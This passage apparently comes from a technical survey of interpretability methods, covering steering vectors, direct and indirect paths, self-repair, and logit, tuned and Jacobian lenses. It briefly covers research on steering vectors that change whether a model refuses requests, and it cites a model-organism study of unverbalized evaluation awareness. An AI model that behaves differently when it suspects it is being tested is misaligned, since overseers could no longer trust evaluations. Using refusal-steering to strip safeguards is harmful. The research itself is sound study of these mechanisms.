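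Park and colleagues use the dual coordinates to turn a probe into an intervention properly. Suppose a researcher wants to bring the score of a probe with weights $\beta$ to some value $c$ while changing the output as little as possible. This means minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{h_0}\|P_h)$ under the condition that $\beta\cdot h=c$. The slope of the divergence with respect to $h$ is $\phi(h)-\phi(h_0)$, and at the minimum it must point along $\beta$. So

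$$\phi(h)=\phi(h_0)+t\beta$$

for some number $t$. The researcher should add the probe's weights to the dual coordinates, not to the activation. Park and colleagues call this dual steering.

Their theorem also covers the side effects of steering. After "He is my", a model might predict "father", "uncle" or "friend". Ideally, steering from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Dual steering changes unrelated predictions like "friend" as little as possible if two conditions hold. The probe must measure the concept equally well for all activations with the same score, and the probability of a word such as "mother" must split into a part for gender and a part for being a parent. The researchers call the first condition stringent and accept that the second may fail in practice.

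One test steered the model Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a text that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe to the activation shifted some probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". It also preserved unrelated predictions better across the other concepts tested. Ordinary addition sometimes did about as well, for instance when nearly all the probability was already on the relevant pairs of words.

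For any single prompt, dual steering still ends at $h$ plus some vector, so the reweighting formula still applies. But the vector differs from prompt to prompt, so in general "the model moved along this direction" and "the model became more likely to use third-person verbs and otherwise stayed the same" are different explanations, even at the last layer.

This work developed from an earlier attempt to put probes and steering vectors in one space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave two definitions of what it means for a concept to be a direction. One uses the vectors of output words and corresponds to probing, and the other uses the vectors of contexts and corresponds to steering. To connect them, they replaced the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, built from the covariance of the unembedding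 rows across the vocabulary. It makes two concepts perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning that either can change without the other. With this inner product, they could construct both a probe and a steering vector for a concept from the same pairs of words.

The 2026 paper, whose authors include the same three researchers, criticizes this approach. Adding the direction for gender might change the logit difference between "king" and "queen" and leave the one between "king" and "King" unchanged. But probabilities depend on all the logits, so controlling a few differences isn't enough to control the output. Perpendicular directions may also be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical analysis of this line of work, found that the perpendicular patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

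### Direct and indirect paths

Park and colleagues' results apply only to vectors that feed straight into a softmax, but researchers usually steer at middle layers. A vector added there can affect the output in two ways. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector itself reaches the unembedding by what is called the direct path. The vector also changes what later layers add to the stream, which is the indirect path.

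McGrath and colleagues define the corresponding effects through interventions. The total effect of changing an activation is the change in the output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when the activation changes but all other components keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the activation keeps its original value but the later components take the values they would have had after the change. If the normalization's scale also stays fixed, multiplying the vector by the unembedding gives the direct effect. The exact case therefore describes the direct path from any layer, but not the indirect one.

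For small vectors, Gupta writes the change in the logits as

$$\Delta z\approx \widetilde{W}v+\widetilde{W}Mv,$$

where $\widetilde{W}$ is the unembedding combined with the local effect of the final normalization, and $M$ collects the responses of all the later layers. The first term is the direct path and the second is the indirect path. If the direct path raises the log-odds of "Okay" by 0.5 and the later layers add 1.5, a researcher who only multiplies $v$ by the unembedding will find a quarter of the effect.

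The direct path to the next-token prediction also exists only at the current position. A vector at an earlier position can reach that prediction only through attention, so when an experimenter steers at every position of a prompt, much of the intervention has no direct path to it.

Gupta proposes a test that separates the paths. The researcher lists the words that seem to matter, such as "lie" and "honest" for a vector related to deception, and removes from $v$ the part that directly changes their logits. If the remaining vector still changes the behavior, the direct effect on those logits can't be the whole explanation. If the effect on behavior disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed part might also have worked through later layers, in which case its direct effect on the logits was incidental.

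Researchers can use the same split to extend the geometry of the softmax to earlier layers. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the approximation that, for small changes $\Delta$ to the final vector, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current probabilities. This is half the variance of the push on the logits. In the three-token example, the approximation gives 0.37 and 0.014, while the exact values are 0.42 and 0.030, because a push of one logit is not small.

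To apply this at an earlier layer, they use the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that shows how a small change at that layer alters the final vector. (The Jacobian lens, a way to translate activations into words, is also based on such a matrix.) A change $\delta$ at the earlier layer then costs about

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top J^\top H J\,\delta.$$

They use this formula to calculate the direction that changes a concept by a given amount with the least disturbance to the output. They tested it on three changes to verbs, such as "run" to "running", and compared it with other methods that changed the concept by the same amount. On GPT-2 Small, the median disturbance to unrelated words was 1.4 times as high with contrastive activation addition as with their direction, and 6.5 times as high with a vector from a single pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition caused less disturbance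 than their direction in about 31% of cases. All three concepts correspond to clear pairs of words, which makes them unusually easy to define in terms of outputs.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used a similar approach to choose a steering strength. They split the change in the logits into a linear part, from the Jacobian, and a remainder due to curvature. They then set the strength to keep the estimated KL divergence at each step below 0.001. At this strength, a vector for concise reasoning shortened one model's answers to school mathematics problems by 67% with no loss of accuracy. A shift that looks negligible at a single token can therefore substantially change a whole response. However, the limit is only an estimate, because the researchers calculated its constants from 50 examples.

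### From the last layer to the one before it

The steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning show how quickly the simple translation fails. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the same six benchmarks with its last-layer vector, and with the word that this vector boosted most at the start of a response ("To" for Qwen and "Step" for Llama).

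| | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampling | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 24.8 | 14.3 | 21.5 | 11.7 |
| Word added to the prompt | 35.5 | 25.5 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| Last-layer vector | 38.7 | 29.4 | 21.6 | 14.7 |

For Qwen, multiplying the vector by the unembedding gave "To" a score of 42.5, while no other token scored above 20. These scores aren't changes in logits, because the calculation leaves out the final normalization, but they show which token the vector favors. The researchers then compared probabilities with and without the vector on 256 prompts. Although they added the same vector at every position, "To" gained probability mainly at the start of the response. The exact case predicts this, because adding the vector has a large effect where "To" is already a plausible next word and almost none where another word is much more likely.

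The word "To" alone also recovered about three-quarters of the gain under greedy decoding, so for this vector the output-level explanation "it makes the response start with 'To'" is mostly right. It doesn't account for the other 3 to 4 points of accuracy, which may come from smaller effects on other tokens or at later positions.

The table also shows that switching the unchanged Qwen model from sampling to greedy decoding raised its accuracy by 10.5 points, about as much as adding "To". With greedy decoding, many single-layer vectors matched the result of steering all layers at once, which none of them did under sampling. The researchers suggest that a single vector works on the right mechanisms but can't concentrate the model's predictions enough. A comparison under sampling alone could therefore confuse a vector's effect on reasoning with its effect on randomness.

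The vector at the second-to-last layer raised Qwen's accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. Only one layer remained after it, so the researchers could test each route by adding the vector at different points. When they added it after the remaining layer, leaving only the direct path, accuracy fell but stayed higher than without the vector. When the vector bypassed attention but passed through the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain. Adding it to just one of the four value projections in attention recovered the full gain.

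To see why this works, it helps to separate two jobs that attention does. Queries and keys determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and values determine what information comes from it. The weights always sum to one. If a head gives two positions weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and an experimenter adds the same vector $s$ to both values $a$ and $b$, the result is

$$0.7(a+s)+0.3(b+s)=0.7a+0.3b+s.$$

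The head passes on the steering vector $s$ in full, whatever the attention weights are. Attention therefore adds a fixed, transformed copy of $s$, which the MLP then processes. The derivation ignores the normalization before attention, but an experiment supports its conclusion. The researchers trained a new vector to be added after attention, and it reached 38.8% accuracy, the same as the original.

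The effects on words were also less uniform than at the last layer. The second-to-last layer's vector still favored "To", but at the start of paragraphs. It also made "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", which might keep the model from finishing too early, and it favored line breaks and the symbols that begin comments in Python code. An output-level explanation of this vector would need to list the words and the contexts in which each becomes more likely.

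Vectors at two of Qwen's later layers performed much worse than their neighbors. The researchers traced the problem to the normalization at the start of the next layer. A vector they trained to enter just before this step reached 21.1%, compared with 35.2% for one that entered just after it.

In Llama, the last-layer vector had little effect and was not closely aligned with any single token. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked slightly better than the vector did, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later positions. At the second-to-last layer, bypassing attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. The explanation of Qwen's last layer therefore applies only to Qwen so far, and researchers need to check it again for each new model.

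### Different vectors that use the same route

If later layers produce much of a vector's effect, two vectors that look unrelated might still have the same effect for the same reason. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, tested this with vectors that change whether a model refuses a request. They obtained vectors for two models by taking a difference of means and by two kinds of training. Within each model, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

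For each vector, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that can reproduce most of the steering effect. About a tenth of the connections was enough. The circuits for different vectors shared roughly 90% of their connections, and the circuit for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

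As in Sinii and colleagues' experiments, the steering vectors had little effect through the attention weights. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the weights as they were without steering, steering lost an average of 8.83% of its effect across three models. When they froze the attention values instead, it lost 64%. For one vector, the direct path favored only meaningless fragments of text. The same vector favored words such as "forbidding" and "never" after the value path of certain attention heads had transformed it. A researcher who examined only the direct path would have found no connection between this vector and refusal.

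Given these results, a low cosine similarity doesn't show that two activation-level explanations are different, because the vectors may work through the same components. Many different vectors can also fit the same behavior equally well. A vector that makes no sense when multiplied by the unembedding may still have a clear effect on words through the indirect path. But the study covers only one concept and one layer in each model. The vectors also entered at the same layer and produced the same behavior, which probably made their circuits more likely to overlap.

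### When later layers cancel part of an effect

The indirect path can also work against the direct one. McGrath and colleagues found that this was common in a study of factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ablated one layer's output at a time by replacing it with the output from a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should remove the layer's own contribution and might also disrupt later layers.

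After a layer was ablated, later layers partly compensated in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. Also, some late MLPs normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, and they reduced it less without the layer that had promoted it. Together, these responses, which researchers call self-repair, restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also happens with single attention heads and on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. In practice, the amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

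Part of the repair comes from the final normalization, which doesn't need any later layer to respond. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization's scales before and after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head's direct contribution is 0.5, and removing the head shortens the residual stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27. The 2% increase in the other contributions offsets almost half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on average, normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they describe this as a rough indication.

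Self-repair makes it harder to test whether a direction is responsible for an output shift. If the direction directly adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a word but removing it lowers them by only 0.2, it isn't obvious which number an activation-level explanation should predict. If a later component always cancels 60% of the direction's contribution, 0.2 is the direction's real net effect. If later layers compensate only because the ablation puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, 0.2 is partly an artifact of the experiment.

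Recent evidence favors constant cancellation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of a signal instead of only removing it, and measured how later components responded. In four models, the response was linear for 68 of the 81 directions they examined, with the same slope with and without an ablation. They conclude that most apparent repair comes from counterweights already active in the intact model. Their experiments cover only one task, judging factual claims, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports corrections between layers during normal operation, several times on nearly every token.

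A model may also partly cancel a steering vector, since a component that subtracts part of a natural signal may do the same to an artificial one. Researchers can detect this by measuring the direct and total effects separately and testing several strengths. For ablations, Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping the normalization's scale fixed and not replacing outputs with zeros, because zeros change the length of the residual stream the most.

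## Translating an activation into words

To compare a steering vector with an output-level explanation, a researcher has to express the vector in terms of the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix gives its full effect on the output only after the last layer, because at earlier layers the product leaves out the vector's indirect effect through the layers that follow.

A lens is a method that turns an activation from an earlier layer into a ranking of the vocabulary. It replaces the remaining layers with a much simpler computation. The three main lenses can rank different words first for the same activation because each measures something different.

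### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, skips the remaining layers altogether. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ as if that were the last layer:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This lens needs no fitting. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at this layer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between two candidate tokens' scores as an estimate of the log-odds at that layer. If "yes" scores 1 higher than "no" at layer 20 and 3 higher at layer 25, the layers in between have moved the estimate by 2, though some of this can come from a change in the normalization's scale.

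The logit lens treats the later layers' contributions as zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes two ways this can cause errors. Later layers may add much the same thing to every activation, so leaving it out distorts every reading. The model may also store the same information along different directions at different layers, and the unembedding only suits the last layer.

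"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured the logit lens's distortion in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the lens's probability for each token over many positions and comparing these averages with the model's own. The KL divergence between the two sets of averages was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens got even the averages wrong, which a lens could get right despite errors at individual positions. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word at more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

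### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens addresses both problems with an affine map, which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned\ lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

The offset stands in for what later layers add on average, and the matrix translates between the directions that the two layers use. To fit them, the researchers left the model unchanged and minimized

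$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big],$$

where $p$ is the model's final output at a position and $q_\ell$ is the lens's output at the same position. They started from the logit lens ($A_\ell$ as the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ as zero) and trained for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens in total. The tuned lens therefore answers the question of what the model will finally predict at this position, as far as an affine map can tell from the activation.

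A lens trained to predict the output might rely on information that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by erasing one direction $v$ at a time, which means setting every activation's value along $v$ to the average value. They defined the influence of $v$ as

$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $r(h,v)$ is the activation after the erasure and $f$ is either the lens or the rest of the model. They searched for the directions with the most influence on the lens and then erased the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the two influences was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model.

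A second test replaced the activation's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another input, then compared the resulting change in the lens's output with the change in the model's output. In Pythia-160M, the two changes agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests show that the lens relies on information that also matters to the model, but not that the lens's top word names what the layer has computed so far. Suppose a direction stands for "spider" and later layers use it to compute the number of legs. Erasing it would make "eight" less likely in both the lens's output and the model's. The lens would pass both tests, although the model hasn't yet computed the number at this layer.

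### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses derivatives instead of predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The matrix $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ shows how a small change in the activation at position $t$ alters the final vector at position $t'$. Since this matrix differs from prompt to prompt, they averaged it over positions $t$, over the present and later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

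$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{Jacobian\ lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Fitting this lens requires only the model's derivatives, not target outputs. The lens identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across contexts.

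All three lenses also work on a steering vector $v$. Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives $W_Uv$, the direct path. The tuned lens gives $W_UA_\ell v$, because its offset cancels when we compare activations with and without $v$. The Jacobian lens gives $W_UJ_\ell v$. If we count only effects on the present position, $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix plus the average response of the later layers, so $W_UJ_\ell v$ combines the direct path with an estimate of the indirect one.

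The Jacobian lens also assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the lens ranks tokens by the dot product of their directions with the activation alone, because the normalization divides all scores by the same number. An experimenter can therefore use the same direction to measure a concept and to add it. Barez and colleagues consider this an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which researchers use mainly for decoding.

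Averaging also loses information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) divides an activation's effects into those common to all contexts and those specific to one. If some common effects persist across tokens, they dominate the average, while effects that fade or fluctuate quickly largely drop out. For example, a direction that promotes a word only in legal documents might hardly appear in the lens's output.

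### One activation, three readings

A small example shows how the three lenses can give different results. Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and its vocabulary consists of "web", "spider" and "eight". The three numbers in its final vector are the logits of these words, in that order, and there is no normalization.

At a middle layer, the activation is $(x,0,0)$, where $x$ is 1 if the model has inferred that the animal is a spider and 0 otherwise. The later layers remove $x$ from the first coordinate, add $2x$ to the second, and add 4 to the third if $x$ is above one half. When $x$ is 1, the final vector is $(0,2,4)$ and the model answers "eight".

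| Lens | Logits for "web", "spider", "eight" | Top word | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0, 0) | "web" | 0.58 |
| Tuned lens | (0, 2, 4) | "eight" | 0.87 |
| Jacobian lens | (0, 2, 0) | "spider" | 0.79 |

The logit lens gives "web" because the middle layer happens to store its inference where the unembedding reads "web". The tuned lens is trained on final vectors, which are $(0,0,0)$ when $x$ is 0 and $(0,2,4)$ when $x$ is 1. An affine map can reproduce both cases exactly, so the lens predicts the answer perfectly. The Jacobian lens depends on how a tiny change in $x$ affects the logits. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.01 adds 0.02 to the logit of "spider" and nothing to that of "eight", because $x$ was already above one half.

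If a researcher found a steering vector along $x$, these readings would suggest three different output-level explanations. "Eight" correctly identifies the model's next word, and "spider" the step that leads to it.

### Why a prediction and a derivative can differ

A lens trained by regression, such as the tuned lens, captures whatever usually follows from an activation, including results that later layers compute from it and anything else that tends to occur in the same contexts. Its output may therefore show what the model will compute later. An averaged derivative shows what the activation itself promotes, because it measures only the effect of slightly strengthening that activation. Such a small change rarely switches later computations on or off, so the derivative mostly leaves out their results.

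But this difference isn't guaranteed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear prediction of the output through a result related to Stein's lemma. For a quantity $g(x)$ that depends only on $x$, where $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)\,g(x)\big].$$

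The left side is the average derivative, and the right side gives the coefficients of a linear regression of $g$ on $x$. Under these conditions the two are equal, however nonlinear $g$ is.

In the spider example, they differ because $x$ is always 0 or 1 and never close to one half. Suppose $x$ instead followed a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of one half, the same values it has when 0 and 1 are equally common. Many activations would then lie near the point where the third logit jumps. The average derivative would be about 3.2 for "eight" and 2 for "spider", so the Jacobian lens would also rank "eight" first.

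The argument for the Jacobian lens therefore depends on how real activations behave. They aren't Gaussian, and the output also depends on activations at other positions. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that these differences from the idealized assumptions matter in practice. They built a "template lens" by contrasting the average activation just before a given word with the averages for other words. Under the idealized assumptions, Stein's lemma implies that it should approximate the Jacobian lens, but in early layers it sometimes went straight to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

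### Tests on intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompts that required a known intermediate concept, such as the spider in the example. The concept appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's next word. The Jacobian lens found it more often than the other lenses on all six kinds, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens did worst, and it almost never found the concept on two kinds of prompts where the next token was a period or a line break.

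On one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens already showed "red" 38% of the way through the model and kept showing it. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the model, but "Mars" and "red" in later layers.

The order reversed when the researchers measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Which lens is better therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to know the next token or the steps leading to it.

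A lens could also show a plausible intermediate step that the model never uses. The researchers tested this with a coordinate swap. Let $v_s$ be the Jacobian lens's direction for a word such as "spider", $v_t$ its direction for a replacement such as "ant", and $V$ the matrix with these two columns. They computed how much of each direction the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h\leftarrow h+V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c)-c\big).$$

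Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amount of each direction even if the two directions overlap. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would afterwards have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything perpendicular to both directions would stay the same.

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this swap changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the answer implied by the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded less often.

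The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. If both swaps worked by changing the answer directly, they should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier.

Whether a swap worked depended on the concept and the task. The researchers applied the same swap, such as "France" to "China", to several questions about a country, including its capital and its continent. With similar sets for months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens's output before the swap.

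In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's output in both tasks. So even when an activation is correctly translated into a word, each behavior the word is supposed to explain needs a separate test.

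### Later tokens and the results on GPT-2

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for the later layers and includes effects on later tokens. Most of its measured advantage comes from including those effects. A version limited to effects on the current token is only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts, although it may give clearer results in some middle layers.

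In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) show why later tokens matter. They gave the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the name of the city, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. The word after "Dallas" is "is", so "Texas" is a poor guess for the next token, but the model needs it to predict "Austin" after "is".

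Output-level explanations often concern the next token. But if the Jacobian lens translates a steering vector as "Texas", steering with that vector won't necessarily make "Texas" more likely as the next token. The translation could still fit a measured shift in which "Texas" stays unlikely and "Austin" gains probability two tokens later.

An independent test on GPT-2 compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens by recording how highly each ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the tester judged it better at 1 of 23 layers, where the two lenses' typical ranks differed by only one place. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 didn't change the result for the small model.

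This result may not generalize. The main measure was next-token prediction, at which the Jacobian lens also did worst in Gurnee and colleagues' study, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The test also didn't include prompts with a known intermediate concept, where the Jacobian lens had its advantage. Other researchers reproduced several of the original findings on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts.

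It is harder to dismiss the GPT-2 finding that the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, with a gap that mostly grew with distance in the larger model. The lens measures what an activation promotes across many contexts, so it needn't predict the exact words of one text, but one might still expect it to have some advantage on these later tokens. The GPT-2 models may be too small for the lens to work well. If so, the threshold is probably below 1 billion parameters, because Zahedi and colleagues used the lens's directions to change answers in a Gemma model of that size.

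### Translating into sentences

A ranking of single words can't express how concepts relate to one another. "Spider" and "legs" might be parts of a question, a plan or a joke. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore trained a language model to describe activations in sentences. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only this description $z$ and tries to recover the activation $h$ from it. Training rewards descriptions that keep the error $\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2$ small, where $\hat h(z)$ is the recovered activation. The researchers measured success as

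$$\mathrm{variance\ explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

This value is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If an activation can be reconstructed well from its description, the description contains a lot of information about the activation, but some of its sentences may still be false. For example, the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

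Many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For a text on Korean historical records, one description cited a source that did not appear in the text. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim typically harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

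The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to one about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference as a steering vector. This vector changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Free-text descriptions are therefore useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers must then restate as specific predictions about tokens.

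### Choosing a lens and checking its output

Running the model with and without a steering vector shows exactly how the vector changes the next token, so that question doesn't require a lens. Lenses are useful for questions this comparison can't settle. The logit lens estimates the direct path, which matters if the activation-level explanation is that a vector promotes certain words without help from later layers. The tuned lens is best for finding how early the model's final prediction becomes predictable. The Jacobian lens suits claims about an intermediate step or words that may come later.

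For interventions, the choice between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens also depends on where the researcher wants to make the change. Zahedi and colleagues used a series of examples to prompt Gemma to answer a country with its capital. Pushing the last token's activation towards another capital worked for at least 90% of items from layer 7 with the logit lens's direction, but only from layer 28 with the Jacobian lens's. But when they swapped one country for another at the country's token in layer 20, Gemma gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases with the Jacobian lens's directions and 2% with the logit lens's.

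The two directions for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20. An explanation that refers to "the direction for Tokyo" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the lens and the layer.

Even lenses with the same name can differ. According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the published code for the Jacobian lens skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical, and adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. They also describe a successor, the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobian separately within eight groups of similar activations. It then combines the groups according to how well they reveal known intermediate steps in a set of tasks, so its output depends partly on which tasks were chosen.

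A lens should be fitted to the model under study where possible. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refits the Jacobian lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the available one was fitted to the base model. It also leaves out the last layer when comparing lenses, because the logit and Jacobian lenses are identical there.

**Token frequency.** A lens can look accurate by favoring common tokens. In GPT-2, the final normalization includes an offset that adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation is. These amounts correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. In a test on GPT-2, keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's entries made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens were fillers such as commas and spaces, and only nine different ones appeared across all 60 prompts.

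Researchers should therefore look at the words as well as the score. They can also apply the lens to activations from unrelated text and discount any words that rank highly there too. Finding the same word at many layers is not enough, because Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

The standard lenses can only rank tokens, so a word made of several tokens appears as a fragment. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the Jacobian lens gave "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". Their template lens can find such words, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance. Words with several meanings also cause problems. Zahedi and colleagues found that words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower in early-layer readouts at their own token, perhaps because averaging over contexts keeps only a word's consistent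 effects.

The researcher also has to decide which tokens count as evidence for a concept. *Silent Dissent* uses the first token of each important word in a name and drops any token that two candidates share. The choice of tokens can determine the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would output a particular marker. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median score across four benchmarks was 0.531 with one set of words and 0.717 with an extended set. As with any output measure, the researcher needs to fix the list before the test. If a lens finds no relevant words, an activation-level explanation could still be right, because some function vectors work even though no lens reveals their task.

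**Early layers.** In roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers, the Jacobian lens's output was mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to find it. The tuned lens gives plausible words in early layers, but they can be misleading. Its matrix was close to the identity there, and almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every input. A researcher can check for this by giving the tuned lens the layer's average activation. If the top words stay the same, they give no information about the particular activation.

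## Checking readings against interventions

A lens's translation of a steering vector is a hypothesis about what the vector does to the output. Researchers can test it by predicting an output shift from the translation, adding the vector and comparing the result with the prediction. What researchers read from activations doesn't always match what the model does. Some vectors change a model's behavior even though their translations make no sense, and probes can easily decode some information that never appears in the model's output.

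### From a translation to a prediction

Suppose the logit lens maps a vector $v$ to "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The natural output-level explanation is that $v$ makes plural nouns more likely. Before steering on new prompts, the researcher should write down which tokens will become more likely, which similar tokens won't (here, the singular forms) and how large the change will be. Adding a random vector of the same length instead shows how much of the change any vector of that length would cause.

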